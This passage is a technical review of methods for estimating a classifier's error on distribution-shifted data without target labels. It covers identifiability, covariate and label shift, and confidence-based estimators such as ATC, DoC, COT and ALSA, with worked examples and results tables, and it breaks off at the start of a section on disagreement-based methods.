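# Estimating a classifier's error on shifted data without labels

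## The task, and why unlabelled data alone cannot settle it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input (a photograph, a tissue slide, a product review) to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers normally measure its error on held-out examples from the same distribution as its training data. That measurement is sound as long as later inputs also come from that distribution, but often they don't. After a hospital buys a different scanner, or researchers move a camera trap to another forest, the classifier's error rate can differ from the one measured. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, name differences in how people acquire data as a frequent cause of the mismatch between training data and later inputs.

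We can estimate the classifier's error by labelling a sample of the new inputs and counting the mistakes, but labelling takes time and money, and must be repeated if the distribution keeps changing. Unlabelled inputs accumulate without extra work as the system is used. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) gave an early statement of the problem of estimating a trained classifier's accuracy on a set of unlabelled inputs, which they called automatic model evaluation.

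In the standard set-up there is a fixed classifier $f$. There is labelled data from the source, the distribution on which $f$ was trained, including some examples that $f$ has never seen. And there are inputs without labels from the target, the distribution on which someone now wants to use $f$. The wanted quantity is a single number, the target error:

$$\mathrm{err}_T(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim T}\,[\,f(x)\neq y\,]$$

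Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its true label and $T$ the target distribution. Accuracy is one minus the error, and the literature uses both. The task does not involve improving $f$, but in the general case it is no easier than adapting a classifier to new data.

### Confidence, calibration and pseudo-labels

The last step of a neural network classifier, the softmax, turns the network's raw outputs into one positive number per class. These numbers sum to one, so they look like probabilities. The largest is the classifier's confidence in its prediction.

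A classifier's confidence can be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the rate at which its predictions are correct. If it is calibrated on the source, about 80% of the source predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Anyone with labelled source data can check this and adjust the confidences until it holds. The same check on the target requires target labels, and good calibration on the source does not guarantee good calibration on the target.

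A pseudo-label is the class that the classifier predicts for an unlabelled input, used as if it were the true label. A classifier always has zero error on its own pseudo-labels, so they cannot replace the true labels in a test set. They can, however, be used to train a second model, whose behaviour may provide information about the first.

### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between source and target in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the two best-studied forms of shift with an example about pneumonia. A clinic trains a detector in August on chest X-rays from the previous year, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. For months the detector flags about 0.1% of patients. In January the same detector flags 5%, so the distribution of X-rays must have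 changed.

One explanation is an outbreak, in which more patients are ill but diseased lungs look the same on X-rays as before. This is label shift, where the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. The other explanation is that the clinic now sees a different mix of X-rays, but any given X-ray is as likely to indicate disease as before. This is covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given an input does not. Lipton and colleagues connect the choice between the two to the direction of cause and effect. Diseases cause symptoms, so a change in how common a disease is doesn't change its symptoms, and label shift is the natural model. Covariate shift suits tasks where the input causes the label. To show the danger of confusing the two, they describe a pneumonia detector whose only feature is a cough.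 A cough is much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than in an ordinary month, but a clinic that assumed covariate shift would keep using the old probability of pneumonia given a cough.

A real shift need not be of either kind. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes two types of shift found in applications. In domain generalization, the target comes from places absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, the target over-represents groups that were rare in the source. The paper's example is a classifier that identifies land use from satellite images. It was 55.3% accurate on images of the Americas and 32.8% accurate on images of Africa, although both regions appeared in training, so its error depends heavily on which region the images come from.

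Many results depend on whether a shift is hard, meaning that the classifier's true error on it is high. In the image tests in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the threshold was an error of about 40%. Every method tested did well below that level, but methods based on confidence often underestimated the error above it.

### Scores, estimates and how researchers grade them

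Some methods output an error rate, but most output a score that rises or falls with the error. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) benchmark ten methods in *ODP-Bench* and count only a few that estimate accuracy directly.

Turning a score into an estimate takes labelled shifted data, as Deng and Zheng's experiment on handwritten digits illustrates. Their score was the Fréchet distance, which compares two datasets by the means and covariances of the features that the classifier extracts from them. To learn how distance relates to accuracy, they made shifted datasets by pasting digits onto patches of unrelated photographs and then altering the results, for example by rotating or recolouring them. The digits kept their original labels, so the true accuracy on each set could be computed. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy across these sets was about −0.91, and they fitted a straight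 line to predict accuracy from distance. On SVHN, a real dataset of photographed house numbers, the line predicted an accuracy of 26.3%, close to the true 25.5%. But the strong correlation on manufactured data did not ensure an accurate estimate on USPS, a set of scanned postal digits, where the line predicted 50.1% and the true accuracy was 64.1%.

Three measures appear throughout this report. $R^2$ shows how well a straight line fits true error against a score, with 1 for a perfect fit. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's $\rho$) shows how well the score ranks the cases by true error, and 1 is again the best value. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy, so lower is better.

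$R^2$ and rank correlation do not penalize errors of scale. An estimator that always reported half the true error would score a perfect 1 on both, even though it would report 40% error where the truth was 80%. MAE would reveal that problem, but because it is an average, it can hide the cases that matter. For example, an estimator that is off by 2 points on nine datasets and by 22 on the tenth has an MAE of 4. Yu, Yang and colleagues use $R^2$ and rank correlation, whereas *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses MAE, so their results tables cannot be compared directly.

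Much of the evidence comes from a handful of test sets:

- CIFAR-10-C takes the test images of CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten classes, and damages them with noise, blur, snow and other corruptions; the Projection Norm tests used 18 types of corruption at five levels of severity, which makes 90 shifted datasets.
- CIFAR-100-C does the same to a dataset with 100 classes.
- The ImageNet variants start from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C corrupts its images, ImageNet-V2 is a fresh collection gathered by the original procedure, ImageNet-R holds artistic renditions of 200 of the classes, and ImageNet-Sketch holds sketches.
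- BREEDS regroups ImageNet's classes into broader ones, so that the target can contain subtypes that were missing from training.
- WILDS gathers ten datasets with shifts that arose in practice, among them tissue slides from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different cameras and reviews by different users.

The corrupted sets are synthetic, and the rest are mostly natural. Koh and colleagues built WILDS partly because a model that is robust to corruptions may not perform well on data from another hospital.

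### When the target error is identifiable

Suppose we knew the exact source distribution of inputs and labels, $p_s(x,y)$, and the exact target distribution of inputs, $p_t(x)$. The target error is identifiable if it can be computed from these two distributions. In that case, the only remaining difficulties are sample size and computation. If it is not identifiable, no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data will determine it.

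Garg and colleagues prove that, with no assumption on the classifier, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if $p_s(x,y)$, $p_t(x)$ and any assumptions about the shift uniquely determine $p_t(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given a target input.

The "if" half holds because, when only one $p_t(y\mid x)$ is possible, the classifier's error is the probability under it that the label differs from $f(x)$, averaged over the target inputs.

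For the other half, take two classes, 0 and 1, and suppose that two different conditionals, $p_t(y\mid x)$ and $p'_t(y\mid x)$, both fit everything known. They disagree on some set of inputs that occurs with positive probability. Now build a classifier to exploit the disagreement. Wherever $p_t$ gives class 1 a higher probability than $p'_t$ does, the classifier predicts 0. Wherever $p_t$ gives class 1 a lower probability, it predicts 1. On every disputed input this classifier is more likely to be wrong under $p_t$ than under $p'_t$, and the gap in its overall error works out as

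$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t(x)}\,\big|\,p_t(1\mid x)-p'_t(1\mid x)\,\big| > 0$$

Two worlds can have the same source data and the same target inputs while the same classifier has a different error in each. An estimator receives identical evidence in both worlds and has to give the same answer, so it is wrong in at least one.

Estimating target error is no easier than adaptation, because knowing the target error of every possible classifier would determine $p_t(y\mid x)$, and therefore the best classifier for the target.

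Garg and colleagues draw the corollary that, without assumptions on the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every shift, because any method that is right in one of the two worlds must be wrong in the other.

The proposition makes no assumption about the classifier, so its proof can use one chosen according to where the two possible worlds differ. A practitioner instead has one particular network, trained in the ordinary way. That network's error is identifiable if it is the same in every possible world, even if individual labels differ between worlds. The proposition therefore leaves room for a method that works on trained networks because of some regularity in how they fail. But that regularity is an assumption that the unlabelled data cannot confirm.

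Unlabelled data can fall short even without a shift. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, studies an evaluator whose labelled examples may have leaked into training, with source and target the same. The evaluator can also draw fresh unlabelled inputs and query the model on them. Suppose several labelling rules fit the labelled examples, and the model's builder picked one of them at random. The model's error is zero if that rule is the true one and nonzero otherwise, but its answers are the same in both cases. Talwar proves that the evaluator's estimation error then cannot shrink to zero, however many unlabelled inputs it gets. For rules that compute the parity of some subset of $d$ bits, the evaluator needs a number of labels that grows in proportion to $d$. Held-out source labels avoid this problem for the source error, but the target has no labels to hold out.

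Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, find the same obstacle in a related problem, where a classifier returns a set of plausible labels that should include the true one at a promised rate for every class. They take two target distributions with identical inputs, only one of which has a certain class in a certain region. A rule that uses no target labels cannot distinguish the two. To keep the promised rate in both, it has to include that class throughout the region, which makes its sets larger than necessary in the distribution where the class is absent from the region. More unlabelled inputs do not help, because the inputs are the same in both distributions. Han and colleagues limit this result to unrestricted shift, and note that guarantees become possible again under an assumed link between source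 and target.

### Two assumptions that make estimation possible

Covariate shift and label shift are both links of this kind, and each gives an explicit formula for the target error through importance weighting. This method reuses the labelled source examples and weights each mistake by how much more common that kind of example is in the target than in the source. The correct weight is $p_t(x,y)/p_s(x,y)$, the ratio of the target and source joint distributions. Estimating this ratio directly would require target labels, and each assumption removes that requirement by cancelling a factor.

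Under covariate shift $p_t(y\mid x)=p_s(y\mid x)$, so the label part cancels and only the inputs remain:

$$\mathrm{err}_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\right]$$

$S$ is the source distribution, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Both densities are over inputs alone, so the formula needs no target labels. It does require every input possible in the target to be possible in the source, because weighting source examples cannot account for inputs the source never contains. This requirement fails when a classifier trained on photographs is used on sketches. Even where it holds, estimating a ratio of densities over images is hard, and Lipton and colleagues note that the usual kernel methods do poorly in high dimensions.

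Under label shift $p_t(x\mid y)=p_s(x\mid y)$, and the part that cancels is the other one:

$$\mathrm{err}_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\right]$$

There is now one weight per class, which is far more manageable than one per input. The snag is that $p_t(y)$, the class proportions in the target, is a fact about labels that nobody has seen. Lipton and colleagues recover it from the classifier's own predictions. A prediction depends on the true label only through the input, so if inputs within each class look the same in source and target, the classifier also confuses the classes at the same rates in both. Writing $\hat y$ for the predicted class,

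$$p_t(\hat y)=\sum_y p_s(\hat y\mid y)\,p_t(y)$$

The left side comes from counting predictions on unlabelled target inputs, and the confusion rates $p_s(\hat y\mid y)$ come from labelled source data. This leaves a system of linear equations in the unknown class proportions.

The method requires that every class in the target also occur in the source and that the matrix of confusion rates be invertible, which it is not if the classifier cannot tell two classes apart at all. The classifier need not be accurate or calibrated, but the error bound gets worse as the matrix gets closer to being non-invertible, so a classifier that barely separates two classes gives unreliable weights.

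### One set of inputs, two answers

A toy example shows how much the error estimates under the two assumptions can differ. Two classes, 0 and 1, are equally common in the source, and the only possible inputs are $a$ and $b$. Input $a$ appears with probability 0.9 in class 0 and 0.3 in class 1. The classifier predicts 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. It is wrong on the 5% of source cases that are class 0 with input $b$ and the 15% that are class 1 with input $a$, so its source error is 20%.

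The share of inputs that are $a$ falls from 60% in the source to 36% in the target. Unlabelled data contains no information beyond these proportions, however much of it there is.

Assume covariate shift. The weights are $0.36/0.60=0.6$ for $a$ and $0.64/0.40=1.6$ for $b$, so the target error is $0.6\times 15\%+1.6\times 5\%=17\%$.

If we instead assume label shift, the share $q$ of class 0 in the target satisfies $0.9q+0.3(1-q)=0.36$, which gives $q=0.1$. The weights are $0.1/0.5=0.2$ for class 0 and $0.9/0.5=1.8$ for class 1, so the target error is $0.2\times 5\%+1.8\times 15\%=28\%$.

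| | Source | Target, if covariate shift | Target, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0, input $a$ (correct) | 45% | 27% | 9% |
| Class 0, input $b$ (wrong) | 5% | 8% | 1% |
| Class 1, input $a$ (wrong) | 15% | 9% | 27% |
| Class 1, input $b$ (correct) | 35% | 56% | 63% |
| Share of input $a$ | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| **Error** | **20%** | **17%** | **28%** |

Under one answer the classifier got better, and under the other it got worse. Without either assumption, the inputs don't rule out an error of 100%, where every $a$ is now class 1 and every $b$ is class 0, or an error of zero, where the reverse is true.

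Unlabelled data can occasionally refute an assumption. Under label shift, the share of $a$ must lie between 30% and 90%, its rates within the two classes, so a target share of 20% would rule out label shift. A share of 36% is consistent with both covariate shift and label shift. A few target labels would help a great deal, because a quarter of the $a$ cases belong to class 1 under covariate shift, compared with three quarters under label shift.

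Garg and colleagues give a continuous version of this example, with a bell curve of inputs for each class. Their claim that the two assumptions yield different errors for every classifier is slightly too strong, because one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. The printed sign implies that covariate shift gives the larger error whenever class 0 has a smaller share in the target (as inferred under label shift) than in the source. In the toy case that share falls from 50% to 10%, yet covariate shift gives the smaller error. With the sign corrected, some classifiers have the same error under both assumptions, such as one whose threshold is exactly halfway between two equally common, equally wide bell curves. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ, and the toy case provides one.

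### An assumption in every method

Any method that outputs a definite error estimate from unlabelled target data therefore relies on some assumption about the shift, even if its designers didn't state one, as many did not. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), existing approaches rest mainly on empirical heuristics drawn from model outputs, because neural networks are hard to model rigorously.

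The toy case shows how an error estimate can depend on an unstated assumption. Suppose the classifier is calibrated on the source, with a confidence of 75% on $a$ and 87.5% on $b$. Its average confidence over the target inputs is 83%, which gives an estimated error of 17%. That is the correct estimate under covariate shift. Under label shift, the classifier is still 75% confident on every $a$ but is right on only 25% of them. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) estimates error as the share of target inputs whose confidence score falls below a threshold set on source data, so it relies instead on that threshold remaining right for the target data. An upper bound on the error also needs an assumption, since without one the only safe bound in the toy case is 100%.

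*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) shows the same dependence outside a toy example, on images of white blood cells. The task was to pick the best of several image models for a new target without labels, using a score computed from the entropy (roughly, the spread) of each model's predictions. When the classes were equally common, selecting by this score worked as well as selecting with labels, and the score's rank correlation with true performance averaged 0.89. It failed consistently when class proportions were skewed, as a clinic should expect them to be.

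## The case for the model's own confidence

A classifier outputs a confidence with every prediction, so estimating its error from confidence takes little extra computation. The classifier runs once over the unlabelled target inputs and once over held-out source data, and the rest is arithmetic on the outputs. This requires no second model or retraining, and it works even if the classifier's owner won't share its internals. Networks also tend to be less confident on inputs unlike their training data, and on many shifts confidence falls roughly in step with accuracy. Garg and colleagues found that ATC's estimates were off by only 0.8 percentage points on average on natural variants of ImageNet, so the extra computation in a more demanding method has to be justified against errors about that small.

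### Average confidence and Difference of Confidences

Write $c(x)$ for the classifier's confidence on input $x$. If the classifier were calibrated on the target, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy, which suggests the simplest estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\mathrm{AC}}=1-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}[c(x)]$$

Modern networks are often overconfident even on source data. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw outputs by one constant before the softmax, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged. Engineers choose the constant so that the confidences fit labelled source data. In Garg and colleagues' tests on the natural ImageNet variants, temperature scaling cut the MAE of average confidence from 18.1 points to 6.0.

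In 2021, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed a different correction, Difference of Confidences (DoC). It assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same on the target as on the source, so that accuracy falls by exactly as much as average confidence does:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\mathrm{DoC}}=\mathrm{err}_S(f)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}[c(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}[c(x)]$$

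Suppose a classifier has a source error of 10%, an average confidence of 94% on the source and an average confidence of 80% on the target. Average confidence estimates the target error as 20%. DoC adds the 14-point fall in confidence to the source error and estimates 24%. The two formulas are identical when average source confidence equals source accuracy, so temperature scaling often brings their estimates close together. After temperature scaling, average confidence had an MAE of 6.0 on the natural ImageNet variants and DoC had an MAE of 5.8.

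Guillory and colleagues also used the difference as a score. They fitted a straight line from the fall in confidence to the fall in accuracy on labelled, artificially corrupted images, and applied it to six natural shifts and twelve networks. Assuming no loss of accuracy gave an MAE of 23 points. Average confidence gave 9.2, DoC without the line gave 7.2, and DoC with the line gave 5.0. The Fréchet distance tied with DoC at 3.9 points on held-out corruptions, but did worse than average confidence on the natural shifts. So confidence seems to carry information that a general-purpose distance between datasets lacks.

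### Average Thresholded Confidence

Average confidence is accurate only if the confidences are right as numbers. ATC uses only their order. It starts from a score $s(x)$, either the confidence itself or the negative entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the probability is concentrated on few classes. It then sets a threshold $t$ on labelled source data so that the share of inputs scoring below $t$ equals the source error:

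$$\Pr_{x\sim S}[s(x)<t]=\mathrm{err}_S(f)$$

The estimate is the share of target inputs that score below the same threshold:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\mathrm{ATC}}=\Pr_{x\sim T}[s(x)<t]$$

If the source error is 10%, the threshold is the 10th percentile of the source scores. If 35% of target inputs score below that threshold, ATC estimates a target error of 35%.

The inputs below the threshold don't have to be the ones that the classifier gets wrong. On the source, some of them are right, and equally many inputs above the threshold are wrong, so the total comes out correct. On the target, the true error is

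$$\mathrm{err}_T(f)=\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\mathrm{ATC}}+\Pr_T[\text{wrong},\,s\ge t]-\Pr_T[\text{right},\,s<t]$$

ATC is exact when confident mistakes are as common as unconfident correct predictions. The choice of threshold guarantees this balance on the source, but nothing guarantees it on the target. Here is a case in which it fails:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Below threshold, wrong | 5% | 35% |
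| Below threshold, right | 5% | 0% |
| Above threshold, wrong | 5% | 35% |
| Above threshold, right | 85% | 30% |
| **ATC estimate** | **10%** | **35%** |
| **True error** | **10%** | **70%** |

The classifier is wrong on every target input with confidence below the threshold, and ATC correctly counts these inputs, 35% of the total, as errors. But the classifier is also wrong on another 35% of all target inputs, where its confidence is above the threshold. No correct predictions fall below the threshold to offset these missed errors, so the true error is 70%, twice ATC's estimate.

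When Garg and colleagues introduced ATC in 2022, they reported estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their tests covered CIFAR, ImageNet, BREEDS, handwritten digits and four WILDS datasets. These are some of the MAEs, in percentage points, for the version of ATC that uses negative entropy, with temperature scaling for every method:

| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
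|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 13.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, natural variants | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| BREEDS Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| BREEDS Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| BREEDS Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

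The improvement was large on images and small on Amazon reviews, where the older estimates were already good. ATC was still the best of the three on the BREEDS targets with new subtypes, but its average gap of 11 or 18 points is too large for most uses.

Labelled data from easier shifts narrowed the gap between DoC and ATC but didn't close it. Garg and colleagues fitted a line to DoC on Living-17 targets with familiar subtypes and applied it to targets with new ones. This reduced DoC's MAE from 24.4 points to 13.3, while ATC had an MAE of 10.2 without any fitting.

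### Confidence Optimal Transport

Average confidence, DoC and ATC all ignore which classes the classifier predicts. If a classifier trained on ten equally common classes assigns most target inputs to two of them, either the class proportions have changed or it is making many mistakes. Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), introduced by Lu and colleagues in 2023, takes this imbalance into account. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) defines COT as a transport distance between the classifier's softmax outputs and a reference distribution over classes.

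Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) treats each class as a bin that must receive a fixed share of the target inputs, normally that class's share of the source data. Putting an input in the bin for class $j$ carries a penalty of $1-p_j$, where $p_j$ is the softmax probability of class $j$ for that input. COT fills the bins in the way that minimizes the average penalty, and that minimum is the error estimate. Without fixed shares, every input would go to its predicted class with a penalty of one minus its confidence, and the result would equal the average-confidence estimate. Fixing the shares can only raise the minimum, so COT never estimates a lower error than average confidence does.

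Suppose two classes are equally common in the source. On the target, the classifier predicts class 0 for 90% of inputs and class 1 for the rest, always with 95% confidence. Average confidence gives an error of 5%. To match the source proportions, COT moves 40% of the inputs from class 0 to class 1. Each of these contributes 0.95 to the average, and each of the other 60% contributes 0.05, so the estimate is $0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.05=41\%$. This is reasonable if the classes are still equally common, because at least 40% of the predictions must then be wrong. If 90% of the target inputs actually belong to class 0, the estimate could be far too high. COT is therefore less optimistic than average confidence, but it relies on an assumption about class proportions.

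A thresholded variant, COTT, applies ATC's idea to each input's transport cost. It picks a cutoff so that the share of source inputs with costs above it equals the source error, then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs with costs above that cutoff.

### Adding the spread of predictions

Deng and colleagues stack the softmax outputs into a prediction matrix $P$, with one row for each of $n$ target inputs and one column for each of $k$ classes. Their preferred score is the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values (roughly, how far the rows extend along each independent direction), divided by its largest possible value:

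$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\cdot n}}$$

With ten classes and many inputs, the score is 1 if every prediction is fully confident and the predictions are spread evenly over the classes. It drops to 0.32 if the predictions are fully confident but all fall in one class, and to 0.10 if the classifier gives every class the same probability on every input. Average confidence would be 1 in the first two cases, so it can't be used to detect the collapse into a single class.

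Deng and colleagues compared twelve scores on corrupted and natural variants of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CUB-200, a dataset of bird species. Averaged over all set-ups, the nuclear norm reached an $R^2$ of 0.984, COT 0.971, ATC 0.891 and average confidence 0.863. The difference came largely from particular networks. For the ConvNeXt network on ImageNet-C, ATC's $R^2$ was only 0.41, compared with 0.97 for the nuclear norm. But ATC did slightly better, 0.985 to 0.975, on corruptions that imitate three-dimensional effects such as depth blur.

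These $R^2$ figures slightly favour the nuclear norm, because it is only a score, whereas ATC outputs an error rate directly. The nuclear norm also depends on roughly balanced classes. It became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many target examples as the most common class, while average confidence and DoC continued to track accuracy.

The spread of predictions also helps rank models. Deng and colleagues ranked 45 models on Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals. The rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.11 for ATC and 0.77 for the nuclear norm.

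### ALSA: anchors in logit space

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the logits, the raw outputs before the softmax. It is motivated partly by the concern that one threshold may not suit every class. In the paper's example, a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds still makes mistakes at high confidence on one class, while its mistakes on the other soon disappear as confidence rises. ATC applies the same threshold to both.

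ALSA learns from labelled source data how likely a prediction is to be right in each region of logit space. It places a set of anchors there, each with a position $a_j$, a peak value $p_j$ and a decay rate $v_j$. An anchor with a positive peak raises the estimated chance that nearby predictions are right, and one with a negative peak lowers it:

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid z)=\sigma\Big(\sum_j p_j\,e^{-v_j^2 d(z,a_j)^2}\Big)$$

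Here $z$ is the vector of logits for an input, $d$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all three properties of every anchor. If an input's logits are too far from every anchor, ALSA sets the chance to $1/k$, the accuracy of random guessing among $k$ classes. The accuracy estimate is the average of these chances over the target inputs.

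Liu and colleagues report these MAEs in percentage points:

| Target data | Average confidence | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 6.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 9.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds) | 13.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Office-31 (office objects in three image domains) | 38.7 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |
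| ogbn-arxiv (a network of papers, later years) | 9.1 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 1.3 |

ALSA was less accurate than ATC and COT on the corrupted images, and less accurate than ATC on ImageNet-V2. Its advantage is that its MAE never exceeded 10 points on any dataset, while every other method's did on at least one.

The reason for this improvement is less clear. Liu and colleagues argue that the softmax discards useful differences in the size of the logits, but cosine distance also ignores the overall length of the logit vector. The improvement may come more from treating regions of logit space separately and from assigning the pessimistic $1/k$ to unfamiliar outputs. ALSA still assumes that a prediction with a given pattern of logits is as likely to be correct on the target as on the source.

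### Why confident mistakes build up on hard shifts

Temperature scaling calibrates the confidences on source labels but does not ensure that they stay calibrated on shifted data. ATC tolerates some miscalibration, but its error estimate is accurate only when there are as many mistakes above its confidence threshold as correct predictions below it. Garg and colleagues use an artificial problem to show when this balance holds under a shift and when it fails.

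The problem has two classes and two features. The first feature, like an animal's shape, always indicates the correct class, but its strength varies between inputs. The second, like the background behind the animal, usually matches the class in the source data but is not a reliable sign of it, so researchers call it spurious. A classifier trained for a limited time on limited data generally relies on both features.

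For example, suppose the strength of the shape is spread evenly between 1 and 9, and the classifier adds 3 when the background suggests the correct class and subtracts 3 when it suggests the other class. The classifier is right if the total is positive, and its confidence grows with the total's distance from zero. When the background suggests the correct class, the total is at least 4, so the classifier is right and confident. When the background suggests the other class, the classifier is wrong for every strength below 3.

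Suppose backgrounds mislead in 40% of source inputs. The classifier gets a quarter of those inputs wrong, the ones with a strength below 3, so the source error is 10%. ATC's threshold is then at a distance of 1 from zero. The inputs below it are the misleading cases with strengths between 2 and 4, which are also a quarter of the misleading cases. Those with strengths from 1 to 2 are confident mistakes, and an equal number with strengths from 3 to 4 are correct but unconfident predictions.

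If backgrounds now mislead in 70% of target inputs and the strengths stay the same, the true error rises to 17.5%, and so does the share of inputs below the threshold. Garg and colleagues prove that, in their problem, ATC's estimate stays correct however much the link between background and class changes, provided that the classifier gives the shape some positive weight. A change in the spurious correlation alone therefore doesn't make ATC's estimate wrong, although it does make the estimates from average confidence and DoC wrong.

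ATC fails if the reliable feature also gets weaker. Let the strengths in the target run only from 1 to 3, as they might if every shape were faint. All the inputs with misleading backgrounds are now wrong, but only those with strengths above 2 fall below the threshold. The unconfident correct predictions that used to offset the confident mistakes have gone. The result is the table from the section on ATC, with a true error of 70% and an estimate of 35%. The other two methods do even worse:

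| | True error | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10.0% | 6.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Target, more misleading backgrounds | 17.5% | 11.1% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| Target, fainter shapes as well | 70.0% | 20.1% | 23.6% | 35.0% |

ATC's error estimate would have stayed accurate under a milder weakening. If the strengths had run from 1 to 4, there would still have been as many unconfident correct predictions as confident mistakes. The estimate becomes too low when there are fewer unconfident correct predictions than confident mistakes, which is more likely on a hard shift because few correct predictions remain.

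COT and the nuclear norm would catch some failures that ATC misses, namely those in which the mistakes are concentrated in a few classes. But if confident mistakes are spread evenly over the classes, the prediction matrix looks just like that of an excellent classifier. Any estimator that uses only the outputs must then estimate the same error for both classifiers, which is a practical instance of the identifiability problem.

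### How large the optimism is

The confidence methods that Yu, Yang and colleagues tested often underestimated errors above about 40%, for example on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Guillory and colleagues found a more extreme case in ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy was on average 87 points lower there than on ordinary ImageNet images. Estimates from average confidence were off by an average of 47.6 points, and those from DoC, with its line fitted to corrupted images, by 38.9.

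The broadest evidence comes from Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. Garg was also the lead author of the ATC paper, so this is no outsider's attack on the method. The two tested confidence estimates on eleven image benchmarks with several training methods, applying temperature scaling throughout. They found that the estimates usually overstate accuracy and that the gap grows as the true error rises. Besides the MAE, they report how often the estimated error was at least as high as the true error:

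| Method | MAE (points) | Estimated error at least as high as true error | Average gap when accuracy was overestimated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% of shifts | 11.8 |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |

An estimator that erred equally often in each direction would score about 50% in the middle column. Any noisy estimator would show some of the growth in optimism as true error rises, because an estimate cannot be too low when the true error is zero or too high when it is 100%. But that effect cannot explain why average confidence was too optimistic on 88% of shifts.

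The table leaves out domain-adversarial training, which uses unlabelled target data to make the network's internal features similar for source and target inputs. With this training, average confidence and DoC estimated a high enough error on fewer than 2% of shifts, while ATC and COT did so on 18%. One plausible reason is that the training makes the features of target inputs resemble those of source inputs even when the network misclassifies them, so confidence stays high.

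One remedy is to make every estimate more pessimistic by a fixed amount or factor. Rosenfeld and Garg tried both, using all but one dataset to choose the correction and the remaining dataset to test it. The corrected estimates came fairly close to the intended rate of safe predictions but did not reach it, and their average error went up.

Deng and colleagues report an apparently opposite bias: on harder test sets, the scores they compared with the nuclear norm tended to underestimate accuracy. The two findings are probably compatible. Deng and colleagues judged each score against a line fitted to labelled, artificially shifted images, and that line already corrects for the typical overconfidence on those images. A harder natural dataset can then fall on either side of it. Rosenfeld and Garg used the estimates directly, without labelled shifted data, as someone with only source labels and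 an unlabelled target would have to.

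## The case for agreement between models

A single network's outputs do not reveal confident mistakes that are spread evenly over the classes, but comparing them with a second network's outputs can. If two classifiers assign different classes to the same input, at least one of them is wrong, however confident both are. Their average error is therefore at least half the share of inputs on which they disagree. This lower bound requires no labels, calibration or assumptions about the shift. The methods in this section are attempts to turn it into an estimate of the error.

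### Disagreement as an estimate of error

The simplest method takes the disagreement itself as the error rate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}=\Pr_{x\sim T}[f(x)\neq f'(x)]$$

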